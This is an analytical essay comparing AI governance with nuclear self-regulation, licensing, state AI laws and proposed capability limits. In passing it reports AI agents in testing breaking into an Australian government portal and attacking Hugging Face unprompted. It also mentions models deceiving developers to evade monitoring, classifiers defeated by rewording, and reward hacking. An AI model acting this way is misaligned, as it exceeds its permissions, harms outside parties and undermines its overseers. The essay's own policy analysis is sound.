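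That can only be part of the explanation, because in 1979 the limit was $5 million per reactor, which was small compared with the price of a plant. Utilities probably had more to fear from politicians who might close their reactors. The connection with insurance is stronger today, because insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

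Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO also depends on the regulator to get companies to act on its criticism. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that its recovery plan did not deal with senior management's failings, and early in 1988 the chief executive retired and the president resigned.

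### Has INPO worked?

The United States has not had another meltdown at a power plant since INPO was founded. Its reactors also run much more reliably, averaging fewer than one unplanned automatic shutdown a year, down from about seven in 1980. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that price, six fewer shutdowns a year save about $60 million per reactor. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to its work.

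INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and engineers everywhere gained experience. But INPO, which exists for safety, has also been good for production. The savings matter to the four-step argument because utilities accept intrusive inspections partly for the money, as the same habits that prevent meltdowns keep a plant earning. Railways accepted the air brake for much the same reason.

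INPO's inspectors have missed serious problems. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a metal lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC noticing the damage, and the plant's owner had asked to postpone the inspection that led to the discovery. Two sets of inspectors are not fully independent if both rely on the same records and believe that a plant which runs well must be safe.

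### Could AI companies copy it?

Akhil Bhardwaj proposed in October 2026 that AI companies regulate themselves on the model of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. Bhardwaj thinks government regulation remains essential, but that the more immediate question is whether the companies can act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. The worry is that the recent incidents will be followed by a much larger one, such as an agent shutting down a power grid or a city's water supply, and that the whole industry will suffer for it.

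Such companies might want an agreement because each one's safety work also protects the others. Suppose there are five companies, and a disaster at any one would cost each of the five $20 billion. A company that lowers its own chance of a disaster by one percentage point saves itself $200 million on average and saves the group $1 billion. If the work costs $500 million, no company will do it alone, but all five gain if all five do it. Each would prefer to let the other four pay, so the agreement needs inspectors to check that every company does the work.

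The calculation assumes that one company's disaster hurts the whole industry, as it did with nuclear utilities. After Fukushima, Germany resolved to close all its reactors, although they had no part in the accident. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, thinks a single large AI disaster could likewise undermine public trust and hold back the whole industry. There is some sign of this in Australia, where OpenAI's breach prompted the government to plan stricter rules that will presumably apply to other AI companies too.

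The history of driverless cars suggests otherwise. The crash that ended Cruise's programme removed Waymo's main competitor, and Waymo kept its permits and expanded. No utility could have gained customers this way from Three Mile Island, because utilities were regional monopolies whose customers could not switch. AI companies sell similar products to the same people worldwide. Whether they are hostages of one another probably depends on the size of the accident. A moderate one may send customers to a rival, and only a very large one would clearly hurt them all.

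| Condition | Nuclear utilities when INPO began | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Regional monopolies | The same customers worldwide |
| A rival's accident | Threatens every plant | May bring new rules or new customers |
| Sharing a safety finding | Reveals little of commercial value | May reveal what a model can do |
| Equipment | In service for decades | New models every few months |
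| Shared liability | Required by law | None comparable |
| Regulator that can close the operation | Yes | No licence to lose |

From the late 1990s, about a third of American states opened their electricity markets, and many nuclear plants began to compete on price. They stayed in INPO, so monopoly was not essential to the arrangement. But it may have been easier to keep such an arrangement than to start one among competitors.

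AI companies would find it harder to copy the way nuclear plants share information. When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations warns its members that a certain valve sticks, rivals learn nothing that helps them sell electricity. To give a useful warning about an AI agent, a company might have to disclose that the agent worked unsupervised for three days, coordinated with hundreds of copies of itself and found a new type of security flaw. Competitors would learn what the latest training methods can achieve, and criminals might learn about the flaw. A company therefore has both legitimate and selfish reasons to stay silent, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is acting on.

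Companies could share some useful warnings, such as "Check that agents cannot change their own monitoring," while revealing almost nothing about how they train their models. For more sensitive findings, they could send full reports to a small central staff, who would pass on only the precautions. NASA's staff do something similar when they remove names from pilots' reports. Anthropic has let METR see unpublished material, which suggests that an AI company will sometimes show sensitive information to outsiders. Companies would find it much harder to accept inspectors on loan from a competitor, so an AI version of INPO would probably need permanent inspectors who agreed not to join a rival for some time after leaving.

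The companies have already promised some of what such a body would need. On 29 September 2026, their chief executives met President Trump at the White House and announced a voluntary accord. According to *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026), it commits them to strong internal controls, independent outside audits, board supervision and regular cooperation on safety standards. Trump called it "morally binding". Steinbock, who is hostile to the accord, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement and asks who will police the companies.

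INPO has no legal power to enforce anything either. But a utility that ignored it risked trouble with its insurer and, as at Peach Bottom, with a regulator that could close the plant. Trump opposes government regulation of AI, so a company that failed an audit under the accord would have less to fear. Its board and customers might still care if they found out. The accord would therefore depend more than INPO does on publishing the results, which would make companies less candid with the auditors.

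Even in nuclear power, newcomers are reluctant to join INPO. Nine companies are taking part in an Energy Department programme to build advanced reactors quickly, but Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many of the new firms have founders from Silicon Valley and have never built a reactor. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said such businesses question anything that does not contribute directly to profit and have not yet seen how INPO's work can save them money. One company said it was too early to commit, while Oklo, which has had the support of OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join within the year.

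## Regulating the model or regulating its uses

INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years, but the plant did not shut down until the NRC ordered it to. No American agency licenses AI models, and people who want stricter laws disagree about whether those laws should cover the models or their uses.

People who want to regulate models and people who want to regulate uses can both accept Klyman and Piliero's claim that nothing inside a model separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. If that claim is right, an official who inspects a model cannot approve only its good uses. Regulators could approve or reject the whole model before anyone may use it, as they do with a reactor or a new type of airliner. Or they could leave the model unregulated and punish harmful uses. The law treats electricity roughly this way, since anyone can buy it but using it to run a counterfeiter's press is a crime.

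Whether it is better to regulate a model or its uses depends on whether anyone can judge the model as a whole, and whether anyone can catch a harmful use in time. The claim about separability is not enough to decide between them.

### The case for nuclear-style regulation

Many people who compare AI with nuclear technology fear that today's language models will soon lead to an artificial general intelligence that could wipe out humanity. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf calls that risk hypothetical and unproven, but still treats nuclear regulation as a model for regulating AI.

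In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper mostly about military AI, Khlaaf and West (2025) trace the nuclear approach to Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors. Starr gave engineers the job of estimating how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. He left it to the public, through elected representatives and regulators, to decide how much of that risk to accept.

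The second job involves value judgments that measurement cannot settle. On one scale Starr described, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the total days lost are the same. An engineer can count the days but has no special authority to say whether the scale is right.

Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both estimate how dangerous their models are and decide how dangerous a model may be. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study for the Centre for Future Generations, finds that in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk instead, and companies have to show that they meet it.

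### What a threshold needs

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. It is usable only if the harm is defined and someone can estimate its probability. The safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986 are a good example. Under them, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so a plant should add no more than a 1 in 2 million chance.

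Starr had suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, because people routinely accept risks of that size. Traffic crashes, for example, kill about 1.1 of every 10,000 Americans each year. The NRC's goal is 200 times stricter than Starr's limit, and the agency could not have calculated which number to choose.

Once a threshold for acceptable risk exists, engineers can calculate how reliable a protective system must be. Suppose a chemical plant would have an explosion every two years without protection, and the regulator accepts one in 10,000 years. The protective system may then fail only once in every 5,000 times it is needed, a failure probability of 0.02 per cent. Engineers group such requirements into safety integrity levels. This system would need level 3, which covers failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. The lowest level, level 1, covers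 1 to 10 per cent.

Some protections in AI can be measured in the same way. Anthropic's nuclear classifier missed about 5 per cent of weapons questions in preliminary tests, which would put it at level 1. To show that a classifier misses less than 0.1 per cent of dangerous prompts, testers would need to run about 3,000 of them without a miss, and a company could easily generate that many.

Unlike a chemical fault, a person whose question is blocked can reword it and try again. If a classifier misses 0.1 per cent of dangerous questions and each attempt is independent, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. So a failure rate per question means little unless the developer also limits how many attempts a person can make before losing their account.

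### Why AI has no agreed numbers

To work backwards, an engineer also has to know how often the danger would arise without protection. Nobody knows how many people a year seriously try to build a weapon with a chatbot's help, or how many of them would succeed.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why estimates of catastrophic AI risk are weak. A well-founded probability can come from a record of similar events, as when an insurer prices car insurance, or from a precise model, as with the odds in poker. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they offer personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

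Nuclear engineers in 1975 had little experience of meltdowns either, but they knew how often pumps and valves failed. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

Defining the harm is easier, though companies have often not done it. Khlaaf and West complain that promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" are made without specifying how many deaths would count. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, defines a catastrophic risk more exactly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But the law covers any such risk that is "foreseeable and material", and a company cannot tell from those words whether a chance of one in a thousand is acceptable, or one in a million.

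Suppose a legislature filled the gap by requiring each model to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an incident per year. Confirming this from experience would take 300,000 years of operation without an incident, and no analysis of the model's parts could replace that evidence. The regulator would have to refuse every model or accept the companies' guesses. Khlaaf and West would probably refuse military systems, since they want AI to meet the same standards as other defence equipment. Refusing a model that people use mostly to write letters would be much harder to defend.

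### What exactly would the licence cover?

Khlaaf and West's paper also contains an argument against licensing a general-purpose model at all. They hold that engineers can assess safety only for a stated use in a stated environment. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular design against the rules for that kind of aircraft, and have no standard test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence about whether it can safely help an army choose targets.

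By this reasoning, a regulator should license the army's targeting system or a hospital's note-summarising system, rather than the model inside both. Opponents of licensing want something fairly close to this. The two sides still disagree about timing and proof, because Khlaaf and West want the developer of a critical system to show in advance that the system meets a publicly set numerical target.

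They also reject the average human as a standard, though it has worked for driverless cars. AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so they think a good average can hide unacceptable faults. This seems less serious for Waymo, because crashes of every kind count towards the same injury total, than for a targeting system that is usually more accurate than an officer but occasionally mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher.

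### Leaving the model alone

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because the model often lacks the information needed to tell whether a request is harmful. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. The criminal may ask a model to summarise some public profiles and then to write a friendly message to an employee, but a salesperson might ask for the same things. The plan is visible only in the criminal's own software, which combines the results.

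A model could better judge whether a request is harmful if it knew more about the user, for instance from their emails and search history. But then anyone who broke into the model's systems would get the emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve spam filters, browsers and staff training, which already stop phishing emails that people write by hand. For biological weapons, they would focus on the sale of materials and equipment. AI Frontiers similarly warns that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for each sector.

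The two returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue mainly that a licensing regime would have to keep growing. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would also have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps online access to closed ones. They ask supporters of licensing to say where the restrictions would stop.

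Encryption is the best historical example for people who would regulate uses rather than models. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way into private messages, because criminals could use encryption too. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

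Licensing could also create a common-cause failure. If the rules left only a few approved models, thousands of businesses would depend on each of them, and a flaw in one model would affect every business using it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

They recommend resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, but admit that governments have done little about it. A licensing law would apply to a handful of companies, while resilience needs thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to repair their systems, and legislatures to fund the work. Resilience therefore interferes least with AI developers but requires the most from everyone else. It also depends on the repairs coming before the attacks, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

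### The comparison with industrialisation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more political objection to licensing in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (spring 2026). The US Department of War had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Patel thinks a government that behaves like this would abuse any power to approve models. He argues that terms such as "autonomy risk" are vague enough for an official to block a model because it criticises the president's tariffs or refuses to spy on citizens.

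Anthropic had suggested that nuclear power or finance might be a better guide to regulating the most advanced systems than current software rules. Patel prefers to compare AI with industrialisation, because a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas industrialisation changed the whole economy and also produced bombers and poison gas. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons rather than putting every factory under government control. Patel wants AI law to do the same by banning destructive acts such as cyberattacks and limiting what the government may do with AI.

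Governments did regulate some of the general-purpose machines of industrialisation, so it is a less clear precedent than this suggests. After boiler explosions had killed hundreds of steamboat passengers, the US Congress passed a law in 1852 that required the boilers of passenger steamboats to pass pressure tests and their engineers to hold licences. In 1871 it extended the rules to freight boats, ferries and tugs. Electricity is regulated in a similar way, as inspectors check the wiring of a new house regardless of which appliances the owner plans to use.

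Boilers and wiring can cause a disaster without anyone misusing them, so it made sense to inspect the equipment. Inspectors also had a clear test for boilers, which was to pump in water at more than the working pressure and see whether the boiler held. A law requiring an equally general inspection of AI models would be reasonable in principle, but inspectors would not yet have a clear test to apply.

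Patel's comparison also depends on how long legislators have to act. The Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, came in 1925, ten years after armies first used gas on a large scale. Early in 2026 Patel expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. On that timetable legislators could not wait ten years to ban a harmful use.

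The new forecast is also relevant to an exception Patel had already made. If a single company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and was so far ahead that it might take over the world, Patel would not want it in private hands. In the spring Patel thought this unlikely because many companies were competing. Automated research makes a runaway lead easier to imagine, although several companies are automating their research at once and may stay close in capability.

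### Accidents that happen before anyone uses the model

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the comparison with nuclear power when it comes to accidents. They point out that countries never raced to build nuclear power plants the way they raced to build nuclear weapons, because the harm from a plant falls mainly on the country that runs it. For the same reason, they see no clear cause to expect countries to race each other into using unsafe AI, though they still want international cooperation.

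The incidents of 2026 do not fit this pattern well. An American company's agent broke into an Australian government portal, and the Australian government learned of it months later. Even reactors do not always fit it, since Chernobyl contaminated farmland as far away as Wales.

Several of the incidents also happened while OpenAI was training or testing its models. No customer had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a law against harmful uses would have had no user to punish. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that takes instructions too literally will fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones. That is a good reason to expect faults to show up early, but it does not help people outside the company if the early tests harm them.

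The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend helped, since Hugging Face itself stopped the attack. But to prevent another one, developers need to change how they isolate and supervise the models they are testing. Rules about this have to apply to the developer, much as a reactor's owner needs permission to load fuel and not just to sell electricity.

### Hatz and Gibbons on nuclear analogies

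*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web, then followed up the references in the works found there. The 43 works deal with four problems: governing a new technology in its early years, international security, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country.

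Only the last group draws mainly on nuclear power. It is also the newest and, in Hatz's judgment, quite optimistic. Some of its proposals would require developers to show in advance that certain risks are below fixed thresholds. Others would have private auditors check a company's management while a public body tests the most safety-critical models. Still others would adapt the nuclear industry's liability laws.

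Hatz's main finding is that an analogy can be useful without a close similarity. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, make bold proposals easier to discuss, and serve as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. A country that leads in AI could make the same mistake. On this view, finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson.

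That is persuasive, but we can't tell from the 43 works how often the analogy helps. Hatz included only works that examine a nuclear case in enough depth and make recommendations. This was a sensible way to collect lessons, but it would exclude some writers who considered the comparison and found nothing to learn from it.

Rebecca Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A commission that advises the US Congress on China has recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. Such language suggests that the main task is to finish first, but Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats.

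Yet Gibbons finds the comparison helpful on one point. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and some members of Congress want to limit that power. Gibbons sees a similar danger in leaving release decisions to the heads of AI companies. Hatz also recommends using the analogy as a warning, so the two disagree less than it first appears. A researcher can drop the comparison where it stops working, but a slogan like "Manhattan Project 2" leaves out such qualifications.

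### What existing laws attach to

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which would take one H100 chip about 8,000 years at a realistic speed. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue figure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that fines for a first violation reach $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor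 negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

Illinois went further in July 2026. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The European Union regulates both models and uses. Its AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets special rules for others, such as screening job applicants. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and are stricter for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these larger models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

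In the United States, Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

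| Law or bill | What it attaches to | Main duties | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Published framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No such power |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Published framework, faster incident reports | No such power |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No such power |
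| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Models, with more duties for the largest | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Yes, but no approval needed before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Advanced models | Outside evaluation, by evaluators who need no licence | Only if it proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

The incident reports and audits resemble parts of aviation and nuclear law, but California's reports cover less than aviation's do. NASA's aviation reporting system exists largely to collect reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially higher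 catastrophic risk.

These laws also lack the publicly set threshold for acceptable risk that Khlaaf and West want. The figures of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations only determine which models the laws cover. California requires a company to write down its own limits and keep to them, so a company with lax limits can comply more easily than one with strict limits.

None of the laws requires official approval before a general-purpose model goes into operation, the central requirement of both reactor licensing and aircraft certification. Approval in advance puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas Anthropic's draft puts it on the government. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR thought the risk was probably low, but that the report had not ruled it out. On that evidence, a regulator that required proof of safety would have to refuse approval, while a court that required proof of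 imminent catastrophe would have to allow the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not object to the lack of a licensing requirement. They support incident reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, as do most people who want licences, which may be why legislators have passed these measures first. Reports and audits could also provide some of the evidence needed for a threshold, if the laws covered minor incidents and made companies report how much work their agents do.

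### Limits on capability

The proposal closest to advance approval has come from a company. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

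This avoids the need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because it uses ability as a substitute for risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

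For example, if a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two words would be 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity is easy to measure and does not depend on anyone's opinion of a model's answers. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people, who are worse at predicting the next word than even small language models from several years ago. Someone would also have to work out what level of perplexity corresponds to each ability, and then what protection each ability calls for.

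Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he objects that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. InstructGPT is an early example of the gap between predicting text and being useful, since training on human feedback led people to prefer it to a much larger model. A company could game a limit more directly by making its model slightly worse at predicting the texts that inspectors use.

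Kaplan also warns that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This can make a model much better at hacking or running a business without making it better at predicting text. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misalignment will be catastrophic, but they call long-term training towards a single score notorious for producing it. They describe a boat-racing program that learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. A limit meant to slow AI down could therefore lead companies to rely more on a method that tends to produce misaligned systems.
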